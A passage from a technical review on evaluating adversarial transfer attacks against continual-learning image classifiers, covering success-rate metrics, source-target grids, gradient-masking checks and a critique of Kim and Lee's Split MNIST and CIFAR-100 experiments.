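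A lower ASR doesn't even show that the model has become harder to fool on the 300 images it still classifies correctly. Those images may always have been the easiest to classify. If the first version was fooled on only 90 of them (an invented figure), the ASR on these images has risen from 0.30 to 0.40. To compare two versions, the tester should therefore use the images that both classify correctly.

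Researchers don't all use the same denominator for ASR. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divide by the whole test set, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts as a success for the attacker. With their formula, the ASR rises from 0.72 before forgetting to 0.82 after it, instead of falling. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original image correctly. Readers therefore need to check the denominator before they interpret another tester's ASR.

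Forgetting also makes the ASR less precise because it leaves fewer images in the denominator. With 300 images, an ASR of 0.40 has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 20 images the margin is about 21 points, and with none the ASR is undefined. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, kept only clean images that the model classified correctly and had 3,000 of them for each model, but those models had clean accuracies of 84% to 92%. Durgule leaves open how to study attacks on models with much lower accuracy, as continual learners usually have on their early tasks.

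Both measures depend on the attack used. True robust accuracy counts an image only if no perturbation within the budget can fool the model. Carlini and colleagues explain that this is usually too hard to compute. A tester can try only some attacks, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack makes the measured value higher.

The budget ε matters just as much. Cinà and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to plot robust accuracy against ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy, where ε is 0, and falls as ε grows. Some researchers summarize it by the area under it, but Cinà and colleagues warn that this area depends on clean accuracy, so it can't fairly compare models whose clean accuracy differs. Two stages of a continual learner usually differ in this way, so the warning applies to them.

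### Transferred success divided by direct success

To see how much of an attack survives an update, Kim and Lee divide the success rate of the transferred attack by that of a direct attack:

transfer ratio = ASR(*a* → *T*) / ASR(*T* → *T*)

Here *a* is the stage of the attacker's copy and *T* the stage of the target.

The ratio of an old perturbation's success rate to a direct attack's success rate doesn't measure the level of risk, since it is 1 whether both rates are 2% or both are 90%. It also rises if the tester's direct attack is weak. Suppose an old perturbation succeeds 40% of the time and a good direct attack would succeed 90% of the time, but the tester's attack takes too few steps and succeeds only 50% of the time. The ratio is then 0.80 instead of 0.44, which makes the update look much less useful than it was. Testers should always print both success rates next to the ratio.

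Both rates should also come from the same images. Kim and Lee test an attack from stage *a* on the classes the model had learned by stage *a*. For iCaRL on Split MNIST, the ratio for a first-stage copy is 0.774 / 0.953, or 0.81, but the 0.774 comes from two digits and the 0.953 from all ten. If those two digits are easier or harder to attack than the rest, the ratio will reflect that as well as transfer. For the same reason, a rise in ASR from one source stage to the next can't be attributed to the newer copy alone.

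### A table of sources and targets

One number per update is rarely enough, because an attacker may hold any old version and a defender may still have several versions in use. The clearest layout is a grid with a row for each source version and a column for each target version. The invented figures below give the attack success rate (ASR) on images from the first task that all three versions classify correctly when the images are unperturbed.

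| Source of the perturbation | Target: version 1 | Target: version 2 | Target: version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | **0.95** | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Version 2 | 0.60 | **0.96** | 0.80 |
| Version 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | **0.97** |
| Fresh copy of version 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Random noise within ε | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| *Clean accuracy on task 1* | *98%* | *90%* | *75%* |

The bold diagonal shows the direct attacks. Entries to its right are attacks from an old copy on a newer version. The first row shows how a single leaked file becomes less useful to the attacker over time, with its success rate falling from 0.95 to 0.50. The last column shows which leaked file is most dangerous to the current version. Compared with the fresh copy, which is the control, the inherited weights add about 0.15 to the attacker's success rate on version 3.

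The cells below the diagonal matter if some users never install the update, or if the defender goes back to an earlier version. They are not symmetric with the cells above it. In Kim and Lee's test of iCaRL on Split MNIST, perturbations from version 4 fooled version 5 at a rate of 0.941, but those from version 5 fooled version 4 at a rate of 0.843.

Each task needs its own grid, because an average over tasks would hide, for example, that attacks made with the old copy work well on the first task and hardly at all on the third. The grid for task 2 has no row for version 1 unless the attacker can attack a class that version 1 has no output for.

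The grid takes less computation than its size suggests, because the tester computes each set of perturbations once per source and then runs it through every target. For the first task, ten versions need ten sets of perturbations, not a hundred. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used 1,024 images for each model it attacked with AutoAttack. With that many in the denominator, the margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points. This margin covers only the choice of images. Retraining with a different seed could change the results by more, so the tester should repeat the whole sequence of stages several times and report the spread.

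### The success rate averaged over stages

For a targeted attack, the ASR is the share of perturbed images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Liu and colleagues average this over all *M* versions and call the result the sustainable attack success rate:

SASR = (ASR₁ + ASR₂ + … + ASR*ₘ*) / *M*

In their tests the attacker has version 1 of the model, so ASR₁ measures a direct attack and only the later terms measure transfer. For example, across five versions, one attack might succeed 90% of the time on version 1 and 10% of the time on each later version, while another succeeds 26% of the time on every version. Both average 26%, so they have the same SASR, but the second is far more useful against an updated model.

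Their attack has an average SASR of 50.07% on CIFAR-100 and 29.71% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, or about 40% over the two. Without the first version, which is attacked directly, that average falls to 35.45%. A tester who wants a single number should exclude the direct attack and also report the success rate on each version.

SASR does not account for how the model classifies clean images. If the target class is one of ten equally common classes in the test set, an accurate model will assign about 10% of the images to it without any attack. The tester should remove images of the target class and measure how many of the remaining images the model assigns to that class when they are clean.

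Forgetting distorts this measure too. A model that has forgotten the target class rarely predicts it, so the attack fails for a reason unrelated to robustness. Liu and colleagues suspect that this explains their attack's low success against plain stage-by-stage training, where the SASR on CIFAR-100 was 9.38% and the average clean accuracy only 26.23%. Clean accuracy on the target class should therefore be reported with the ASR at each stage.

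### Robust backward transfer

Researchers in continual learning have long measured how later training affects earlier tasks. *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2023), a review, credits the usual measure, backward transfer, to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato in 2017. Cho and colleagues apply it to accuracy under PGD and call it robust backward transfer:

R-BWT = 1/(*T* − 1) × Σ (*RA*(*T*, *t*) − *RA*(*t*, *t*)), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T* − 1

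*RA*(*i*, *j*) is the robust accuracy on task *j* after training on task *i*. A negative R-BWT means the model has lost robust accuracy on earlier tasks. The following example shows robust accuracy, in percent, for three tasks.

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 60 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 35 | 58 | – |
| Task 3 | 20 | 30 | 55 |

Robust accuracy on task 1 falls from 60 to 20, a change of −40, and on task 2 from 58 to 30, a change of −28. The R-BWT is the mean of these two changes, −34. The mean robust accuracy at the end is (20 + 30 + 55) / 3 = 35.

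The R-BWT doesn't include the last task, so it would still be −34 if the final model had a robust accuracy of 5% on task 3 instead of 55%. It also leaves out the robust accuracy of 35% on task 1 after the second stage, so it is the same whether robustness is lost suddenly or gradually.

A bigger problem is that R-BWT measures only the change in robustness, so a model that scores 5% on every task at every stage gets a perfect 0. In Cho and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, adversarially trained versions of two methods had almost the same R-BWT, −19.74 and −19.68, but their final robust accuracies were 2.78% and 8.16%. R-BWT is useful only when reported with the final mean, and preferably with the whole triangle of results.

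Some papers measure the loss from the best past score instead of the score just after learning. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) defines both, with the sign reversed so that a positive number means forgetting. Both measures give 34 in the example above. But if the robust accuracy on a task went from 40 to 50 and then down to 30, the loss would be 20 points from the best past score and 10 points from the score just after learning. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) includes the final score when finding the best one, so forgetting is never negative, and a task that ends at its best score counts as zero, not as a gain.

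In class-incremental learning, part of the loss of robustness would occur even without forgetting. After the first stage of Split CIFAR-100 the model chooses among 10 classes, and after the last among 100, which gives an untargeted attacker many more wrong answers to aim for. The tester can measure this effect by also attacking a model trained on all the classes so far at once. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023) makes a related comparison, between how much robustness adversarial training adds to a continual learner and how much it adds to a jointly trained model. The continual learners gained less in every case.

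R-BWT also measures only direct attacks. The tester computes the perturbations for each score on the version under attack, so a model with a good R-BWT could still be vulnerable to someone with an old copy.

### An early study of direct attacks

Khan, Zaidi and colleagues carried out one of the first tests of this kind in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which first appeared in 2022. Kim and Lee credit the paper as the first to show that continual learners are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. It uses only direct attacks.

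They used only MNIST's handwritten digits. In the task-incremental setting the model learned five pairs of digits, and in the domain-incremental setting two groups of five. In the class-incremental setting it began with two digits and added one at a time. They tested eight methods:

- EWC, an online version of it, and synaptic intelligence (SI), which all penalize changes to important weights
- XDG, which uses different parts of the network for different tasks
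- learning without forgetting (LwF), which uses distillation
- deep generative replay, with and without distillation, which replays artificial images in place of stored ones
- iCaRL, the only one they tested in the class-incremental setting

Khan and colleagues used FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks, each in a targeted and an untargeted form, but they don't state ε. The domain-incremental results omit Carlini–Wagner. They report 20 random seeds for every experiment in their text and tables but describe the plots as averages over ten runs.

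Their tables are hard to use because the captions call the figures for each attack reductions in accuracy, but not all of the figures make sense as reductions. These are some of the results for untargeted attacks, in percent.

| Setting and method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental, EWC | 98.5 | 23.6 | 63.1 | 98.5 |
| Domain-incremental, EWC | 78.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | – |
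| Class-incremental, iCaRL | 90.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

The first row makes sense if its figures are "reductions" in accuracy. FGSM would leave an accuracy of 74.9%, PGD 35.4% and Carlini–Wagner nothing, which is the expected order. If the figures were remaining accuracies, the Carlini–Wagner attack would have had no effect. One entry for online EWC doesn't quite fit the "reductions" reading, because accuracy cannot fall by 98.6 points from 98.2%.

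In the other two rows, for EWC and iCaRL, the figures look much more like remaining accuracies than reductions. If they were reductions, FGSM would have had no effect on EWC and no attack would have lowered iCaRL's accuracy by more than 4 points, yet the paper concludes that all these methods are highly vulnerable. Read as remaining accuracies, though, the figures mean that single-step FGSM did more damage than PGD in both rows, which suggests that something was wrong with the PGD attack. The paper does not give ε, so a reader cannot repeat the experiment to check.

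Khan and colleagues also state that older tasks are easier to attack than recent ones. They base this on plots of accuracy for each task and give no table of the values. The claim may well be true, but accuracy under attack is not enough to establish it, because a model that has partly forgotten a task will score lower on it with or without an attacker. The ASR for each task, measured only on images the model classifies correctly without the attack, would have separated forgetting from vulnerability to attack.

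### Checks for a faulty attack

A model can score well under attack either because it is robust or because the attack is weak. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, write that robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved and that many tests of defences still lack rigour.

Gradient masking is a common cause of misleading results. It occurs when adversarial examples exist but an attacker does not find them by following the model's gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, using attacks designed to get around it.

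They also list five warning signs, which have since become a standard checklist. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) used it to check a new form of adversarial training. The percentages are robust accuracies, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| What should happen | Result for this defence |
|---|---|
| Many steps beat one step | 76.31% with 1 step, 43.65% with 20 |
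| A direct attack beats a transferred one | 43.65% direct, 59.17% transferred |
| A larger budget does not help less | 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at 8, 16, 32 and 64/255 |
| An unlimited budget leaves nothing right | 0% at 255/255 |
| Random search finds nothing that PGD missed | no errors at 100 random points around each surviving image |

PGD can do everything FGSM can, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. A larger budget only adds to the attacker's options. With no limit at all, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so any image that the model still gets right shows that the attack isn't working. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 points or more in the random search. Even a long random search is weak evidence about the worst case, though. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching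 a system that fails one time in a billion.

For a continual learner, the checks on steps and budget apply only to the diagonal of the grid. A transferred attack can fail them even when the tester has made no mistake, because it was optimized on a different network. In Kim and Lee's tests, for example, AutoAttack never transferred better than one-step FGSM.

Once the grid is filled in, checking direct attacks against transferred ones takes little extra work. If perturbations from an old version fool the current one more often than a direct attack does on the same images, the direct attack is too weak. Masking in the old version instead weakens the perturbations made from it, so the leaked copy looks harmless until an attacker tries a better loss. The tester therefore has to run the checks on every version that serves as a source, as well as on the current one.

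Another reason to check each stage separately is that a defender who changes training settings between stages could accidentally introduce gradient masking, which would look like an improvement in the next test. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of work on robustness testing, cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates.

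Passing all five checks does not prove that a test is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that injects random noise into the network and shows none of the warning signs, but fails against an attack that averages the gradient over many random draws of the noise. Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks like this one, which the tester designs around the particular defence. If a continual learner classifies in an unusual way, as iCaRL does by comparing inputs with stored images, an adaptive attack targets that rule as well as the network's ordinary outputs.

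The tester should also keep strengthening the attack until the result stops changing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) did this with a group of networks whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 48%. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and using 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Three runs per image lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack, repeated a few times, lowered it to 0%. Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, advises random starting points and at least 1,000 steps, since any realistic attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

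Finally, the attack software itself may be at fault. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks. They scored each by how close its curve of robust accuracy against ε came to the lowest curve from all the attacks combined, with 100% as the best score. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of APGD, the improved PGD from AutoAttack, scored 90.9%, while another library's scored 26%. They attributed such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Before trusting a library, a tester can run its attack on a public model with a known robust accuracy and check that the result matches.

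## Testing untargeted attacks across training stages

A defender can change a network slightly by training it for one more epoch, a single pass through the same training data. Teaching it a new set of classes changes it far more. Researchers have tested transfer attacks across both kinds of update, starting with epochs.

### From one epoch to the next

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, adversarially trained a network and saved a copy after each of the three epochs before the last. They computed perturbations on the saved copies and used them to attack the final network. As a control, they trained three more networks the same way with different random seeds. They measured transfer with two ratios between the source and target networks, one comparing how many perturbed images each misclassified and the other comparing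 their loss on those images. For the saved copies, every ratio was above 0.93 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The control networks scored lower, which suggests that a shared training history helps attacks transfer.

Zheng and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by reusing old perturbations. On MNIST, taking one attack step per epoch and carrying the perturbation forward over 40 epochs raised the loss as much as taking 35 steps from a clean image. An attacker who has collected several versions of a model could likewise try refining a perturbation on each version in turn. But weights change drastically early in training, so perturbations from those epochs soon become useless, and the training program has to discard its stored perturbations from time to time.

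An earlier copy of a network can be a better source of attacks than a later one, at least when the target was trained independently. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and tried attacks from every epoch on ten independently trained networks. Transfer peaked soon after epoch 50, when the training program cut the learning rate (the size of its weight changes) to a tenth of its previous value. Attacks from epoch 54 succeeded 67.7% of the time on average, compared with 56.6% for those from the finished network.

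Gubri and colleagues link this to sharpness, or how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Sharpness fell when the learning rate was lowered, then slowly rose again as transfer declined. Training methods that kept sharpness low also produced better sources. A later version of a continual learner may therefore be closer to the target but a worse source in other respects.

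### Kim and Lee's experiment

Kim and Lee tested whether perturbations survive whole stages of class-incremental learning. They used Split MNIST in five stages and Split CIFAR-100 in ten. The digit classifier was a multi-layer perceptron, a simple network of fully connected layers, and the photograph classifier was a variant of ResNet, a common design for images. In the main tests, the target was the final version. (They also tried three forms of adversarial training, which lowered the success rates but did not stop the attacks.)

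They compared four training methods that store some earlier examples: iCaRL, GDumb, ER-ACE and ER-AML. The original GDumb keeps a balanced sample of all the classes so far and trains a network from scratch on that sample alone. Kluss and Bunzel explain that ER-ACE, a form of experience replay, uses separate losses for stored and new examples to reduce the bias towards the latest classes. ER-AML has the same aim, but its loss for new examples pulls images of the same class together in the network's internal features and pushes different classes apart.

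The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for transfer attacks from the first and second-to-last versions, and for direct attacks on the final version. It omits PGD, whose transferred success rates were always within 0.04 of those of FGSM.

| Data and method | FGSM, first version | FGSM, previous version | FGSM, direct | AutoAttack, first version | AutoAttack, previous version | AutoAttack, direct |
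|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, iCaRL | 0.774 | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.774 | 0.751 | 0.953 |
| MNIST, GDumb | 0.076 | 0.116 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 0.150 |
| MNIST, ER-ACE | 0.087 | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.004 | 0.065 | 0.188 |
| MNIST, ER-AML | 0.020 | 0.129 | 0.141 | 0.006 | 0.070 | 0.176 |
| CIFAR-100, iCaRL | 0.697 | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.648 | 0.663 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-100, GDumb | 0.701 | 0.972 | 0.802 | 0.110 | 0.727 | 0.968 |
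| CIFAR-100, ER-ACE | 0.836 | 0.793 | 0.795 | 0.443 | 0.487 | 0.862 |
| CIFAR-100, ER-AML | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.745 | 0.273 | 0.375 | 0.835 |

The CIFAR-100 results are bad for a defender. One-step perturbations computed from the first version of the network, which had learned only 10 of the 100 classes, still fooled the final version nine updates later. They worked on 70% to 84% of the images from those ten classes that the final version otherwise classified correctly.

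The choice of attack greatly affects the measured success rate. Against GDumb on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack from the first version succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 97% for the direct attack. FGSM from the same first version succeeded 70% of the time, so a tester who used only AutoAttack would wrongly conclude that the updates had removed most of the danger. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, likewise note that attacks designed to produce a confident wrong answer transfer better than those designed to find the smallest change that works.

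The results do not show which training method is safest. On MNIST, iCaRL was by far the easiest to attack with the first version, while success rates for the other three methods stayed below 0.09. On CIFAR-100, iCaRL had the lowest FGSM rate of the four. In their discussion of CIFAR-100, Kim and Lee mistakenly attribute iCaRL's success rates of 0.697 and 0.836 to GDumb, whose rates were 0.701 and 0.802. The error does not affect their conclusion that old perturbations remain effective.

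### Do later copies transfer better?

Kim and Lee conclude that perturbations from later versions transfer better. With FGSM, this is broadly true on MNIST and for iCaRL on CIFAR-100, but not for the other three methods on CIFAR-100:

| FGSM source version | iCaRL | GDumb | ER-ACE | ER-AML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.697 | 0.701 | 0.836 | 0.732 |
| 2 | 0.704 | 0.728 | 0.853 | 0.759 |
| 3 | 0.743 | 0.677 | 0.746 | 0.697 |
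| 4 | 0.747 | 0.696 | 0.774 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.773 | 0.708 | 0.806 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 0.787 | 0.733 | 0.824 | 0.752 |
| 7 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.769 | 0.718 |
| 8 | 0.802 | 0.713 | 0.778 | 0.711 |
| 9 | 0.822 | 0.972 | 0.793 | 0.731 |
| 10 (direct) | 0.836 | 0.802 | 0.795 | 0.745 |

For ER-ACE, perturbations from the first version did better than the direct attack, and those from the second version did best. For ER-AML, the rates hardly changed from the first version to the last.

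However, the rows use different images because each source attacks only the classes it has learned, from 10 in the first row to 100 in the last. For ER-ACE, the success rate falls from 0.853 with the second source to 0.746 with the third, but the third version may be no worse a source. If every class contributed equally many images and the rate on the first 20 classes stayed at 0.853, a rate of 0.53 on the ten new classes would be enough to produce this drop.

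The table contains a hint that this happened. The rates for GDumb, ER-ACE and ER-AML all rise at version 2, fall at version 3, rise at versions 4 and 6, and fall at version 7. This could be because all three methods learned the classes in the same order, so the same classes entered the test at the same points, and some classes are easier to attack than others. Otherwise, there is no obvious reason why separately trained networks would become better or worse sources at the same versions.

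Chance may also account for part of the ER-ACE result. The CIFAR-100 test set has 100 images per class, so the first row is based on 1,000 images, minus those that the final version gets wrong without an attack. If 300 remained (an assumed figure), the 95% margin of error on 0.836 would be about 4 percentage points, roughly the gap between that rate and the direct attack's rate. Kim and Lee do not report how many images remained or how much the results varied over repeated runs.

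GDumb's jump from 0.713 at version 8 to 0.972 at version 9 is harder to explain. The last two rows share 90 of their 100 classes. If direct FGSM had matched the perturbations from version 9 on those 90, it would have scored about 0.87 overall even if it had fooled no images from the other ten (again assuming equal numbers of images per class). It scored 0.802, while direct PGD reached 0.944, so direct FGSM was probably a weak attack on this network.

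The jump is still unexplained. The version 9 file does not appear to have been overwritten with the final version, because AutoAttack from that file would then have scored close to its direct rate of 0.968, and it scored 0.727. Repeating the experiment with new seeds would show whether the jump is typical of GDumb or specific to one training run.

### Direct attacks that look too weak

The low MNIST rates for GDumb, ER-ACE and ER-AML may not mean that these methods make transfer difficult, because direct attacks on them also did badly. Direct AutoAttack succeeded on only 15% to 19% of images, even with a generous budget of 0.3. By comparison, Goodfellow and colleagues' ordinary digit network had an error rate of 89.4% under a single gradient step with a smaller budget. An adversarially trained network might hold out as well as Kim and Lee's three classifiers did, but these training methods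 aren't designed to give that kind of protection.

A mistake in the attack is more likely than accidental robustness. The attack may have applied its budget to rescaled pixels. Programs usually divide MNIST pixels by about 0.31, so a budget of 0.3 on the rescaled values would change the actual image by only about 0.09. Readers could check this guess against Kim and Lee's published code.

The iCaRL results on MNIST raise a separate doubt because FGSM and PGD have identical success rates to three decimal places at every stage. This can happen if the signs of the gradient never change, because PGD's 40 steps of 0.0075 then add up to the single FGSM step of 0.3. But constant signs would not explain why direct AutoAttack also scored 0.953, since AutoAttack includes a search that doesn't use gradients. Before relying on these figures, a tester would want to know which images all three attacks failed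 on, and whether the attack software used the same nearest-class rule as the final classifier.

On MNIST, a low success rate for transferred attacks is weak evidence that old copies of the network are harmless. The CIFAR-100 rates are more informative because the attacks clearly worked, though a better attack might have raised them.

### Similarity between versions

Kim and Lee attribute transfer between stages to two properties of the network. Its versions resemble each other, so a perturbation that fools an old version moves the image in a direction that also works on the new one. The later version also has a steeper loss, so the same perturbation affects it more.

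They measure resemblance in two ways. For the cosine similarity of the weights, they treat all the weights of a version as one long list. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two versions, then

cosine = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / √( Σ *aᵢ*² × Σ *bᵢ*² )

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares what the networks compute. The tester runs the same images through both versions and records their activations, the internal values that each image produces. For each version, the tester subtracts the average activations and builds a table showing how similar every pair of images looks to that network. If *K* and *L* are the two tables, then

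CKA = Σ *KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ* / √( Σ *Kᵢⱼ*² × Σ *Lᵢⱼ*² )

A CKA of 1 means the two networks' representations of the images are the same apart from scaling and rotation. Swapping two internal units along with all their connections leaves CKA unchanged but can change the cosine similarity between the networks' weights. This difference matters little for versions of one network, because their units normally stay in the same positions.

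Kim and Lee computed both measures on images from the first task and plotted them against the transfer ratio (transferred success divided by direct success). Later versions were more similar to the final one, and their perturbations transferred better. The plot covers only MNIST, where the direct attacks look too weak.

The plot also has very few points, since each method has only four earlier versions. With so few points, any two quantities that rise from stage to stage will correlate strongly. On MNIST, the stage number alone correlates with the FGSM success rate at 0.89 to 0.98, depending on the method. The plot therefore can't separate the effect of similarity from that of anything else that changes with the stage, including the set of test images.

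Kim and Lee cite earlier work for a link between similarity and transfer, including *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), but that paper's results are mixed. Klause and Bunzel compared 20 image classifiers using CKA and several kinds of correlation. They found a possible link for some families of networks and none for others, and no attack showed a consistent correlation across all models. They suspect that some of the high correlations arose only because the success rates differed so little.

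The study's networks had CKA scores between 0.32 and 0.57, a narrow range, and versions of one continual learner are probably much more alike than that. The study therefore gives Kim and Lee's explanation little support, though it doesn't refute it. Similarity was highest in the early layers, lower in the middle, and somewhat higher again at the end, so a tester who reports CKA should say which layers it covers.

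If Kim and Lee used GDumb in its original form, they trained each version from scratch, without its predecessor's weights. Yet on CIFAR-100, FGSM attacks made with the first version succeeded at a rate of 0.701, close to the rates for iCaRL and ER-AML. Architecture and data may therefore be enough to produce a good deal of transfer. Zheng and colleagues' comparison with other seeds suggests that inherited weights can still add to it, but Kim and Lee have no such control for the other three methods.

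### A steeper loss

The second part of the explanation has a basis in theory. Demontis and colleagues treat the target's loss as roughly linear near the image. Let *gₛ* and *gₜ* be the gradients of the source's and the target's loss with respect to the pixels, and suppose the budget caps the overall length of the perturbation instead of each pixel. The best perturbation on the source has length ε and points along *gₛ*. Its effect on the target is

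increase in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖*gₜ*‖ × cos(*gₛ*, *gₜ*)

where ‖*gₜ*‖ is the length of the target's gradient, and the cosine measures how closely the two gradients line up. In a direct attack the cosine is 1.

By this formula, an old attack can become stronger while the versions drift apart. If the cosine falls from 0.8 to 0.5 but the target's gradient doubles in length, the old perturbation raises the loss 25% more than before. In experiments on distinguishing 8s from 9s, Demontis and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, gave a neural network smaller gradients and fewer errors under attack. They warn against comparing gradient sizes across different learning algorithms, so comparing iCaRL's with ER-ACE's, for example, reveals little about which is more vulnerable.

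Kim and Lee use two measures of steepness. The first is the average length of the loss gradient over *N* images,

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ ‖∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)‖

where *J* is the loss and *θ* the weights of the version. They call it the average local Lipschitz constant, a term for how fast a function can change. The second uses the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how the slopes themselves change. They compute the Hessian for the weights of the last layer and take its largest singular value, which is high if the loss curves sharply in at least one direction. Both measures grew from stage to stage on MNIST.

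The length of the loss gradient depends partly on *p*, the probability the network gives to the correct class, so a longer gradient does not necessarily mean the network is easier to fool. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the length is the slope of the score difference multiplied by 1 − *p*. If *p* falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the gradient becomes 40 times as long even if the scores are no more sensitive to the pixels. When a network has partly forgotten its early classes, *p* is lower for images of those classes, so forgetting alone could make *L* grow.

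The attacker also has to overcome the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes. Steeper scores help the attacker only if the margins don't grow in proportion. For example, doubling all of a network's output scores doubles both their slopes and the margins, so the network classifies every image, perturbed or not, as it did before.

The Hessian measure is even less direct, because it describes how the loss changes when the last layer's weights change, whereas the attacker changes the pixels. Kim and Lee take it as a sign that the boundaries between classes are becoming more complex. This is plausible, because each stage divides the same image space among more classes, but a measurement in pixel space would test it better.

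### Attacking the older version with the newer one

Kim and Lee reversed the attack to show that similarity alone does not determine transfer. On MNIST with PGD, perturbations transferred better in one direction between versions 4 and 5 than in the other, even though the similarity between the two versions is the same in both directions.

| Source → target | iCaRL | GDumb | ER-ACE | ER-AML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
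| Version 4 → version 5 | 0.941 | 0.109 | 0.118 | 0.127 |
| Version 5 → version 4 | 0.843 | 0.047 | 0.108 | 0.094 |

The older version's perturbations did better on the newer version in all four cases, although the gap for ER-ACE is small enough that another random seed might reverse it. This comparison is fairer than the one between successive sources on CIFAR-100 because both rows cover the same eight digits, though not exactly the same images. Version 4 has never learned the last two digits and misclassifies them even without an attack, so its success rate excludes them.

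Kim and Lee attribute the gap to the target, version 5, which has a steeper loss and finer boundaries. It also has ten possible answers instead of eight, which gives an untargeted attack more ways to succeed.

The source network could also explain the gap. Demontis and colleagues argue that simpler models make better sources, because their loss varies less with the particular training data and an attack on them is less likely to exploit a quirk of one network. Klause and Bunzel similarly found that attacks tended to transfer best from small or simple networks and to work best on large, complex ones. If each stage makes a continual learner more complex, version 4 is the better source and version 5 the easier target, and either difference would produce the observed gap.

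Attacks that use only the signs of the gradient can transfer better in one direction than the other for purely arithmetical reasons. In the four-input classifier from the discussion of FGSM, version 1's perturbation kept 75% of the effect of a direct attack on version 2, but version 2's perturbation keeps 67% of the effect of a direct attack on version 1, because the weight that changed sign is a larger share of version 1's total absolute weight. A symmetric measure such as CKA or the cosine cannot capture this difference.

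Kim and Lee report a direct attack only for version 5, but one on version 4 would help separate these explanations. It would allow two transfer ratios to be compared, 4 → 5 divided by 5 → 5 and 5 → 4 divided by 4 → 4. If the ratios were equal, version 5 would just be the easier target. If the ratio for 4 → 5 were higher, differences in susceptibility to direct attack could not explain the whole gap.

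### When new classes resemble old ones

Bunzel and Schwarte (2025), in *Evasion Attacks in Continual Learning*, tested FGSM and PGD on a class-incremental learner with CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples from earlier steps largely kept their effect, but their success varied with how similar the new classes were to those the network had already learned.

Similarity between old and new classes could make an earlier attack either more or less effective. Suppose a network learns to recognize cats and then dogs. It now classifies part of the space around the cat pictures as "dog", so a perturbation that previously failed to change a picture's "cat" label may now change it to "dog". But the network also has to learn new features that separate the two animals. If it starts relying on ears instead of fur, for example, an old perturbation aimed at the fur loses some of its effect.

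This result is another reason not to explain transfer by the number of stages alone. An update that adds ships to a classifier of animals may affect old attacks on cats quite differently from one that adds dogs. The order of the classes then matters too, and a tester who tries only one order can mistake a property of the classes for a property of the training method. Bunzel and Schwarte also found that adversarial training improved robustness to specific attacks but lowered accuracy on clean images.

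### A cleaner design

A tester can find out whether later copies make better sources by using every source to attack the same images. The simplest choice is images from the first stage's classes, which every version has learned, limited to those the target classifies correctly when clean. To find out whether the number of possible answers matters, the tester can score the final version twice on the same perturbed images, once letting it choose among all its classes and once only among those the source knew. If an image is misclassified only in the first case, the final version has mistaken it for a class the source hadn't learned.

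If the final version is the only target, an earlier source is always both less trained and further from the target. Attacking version 2 from version 1, version 3 from version 2, and so on keeps the distance at one stage while the source's training varies. Attacking every later version from version 1 keeps the source fixed while the distance varies. Both methods also vary the target, so the tester needs a direct attack on every version for comparison.

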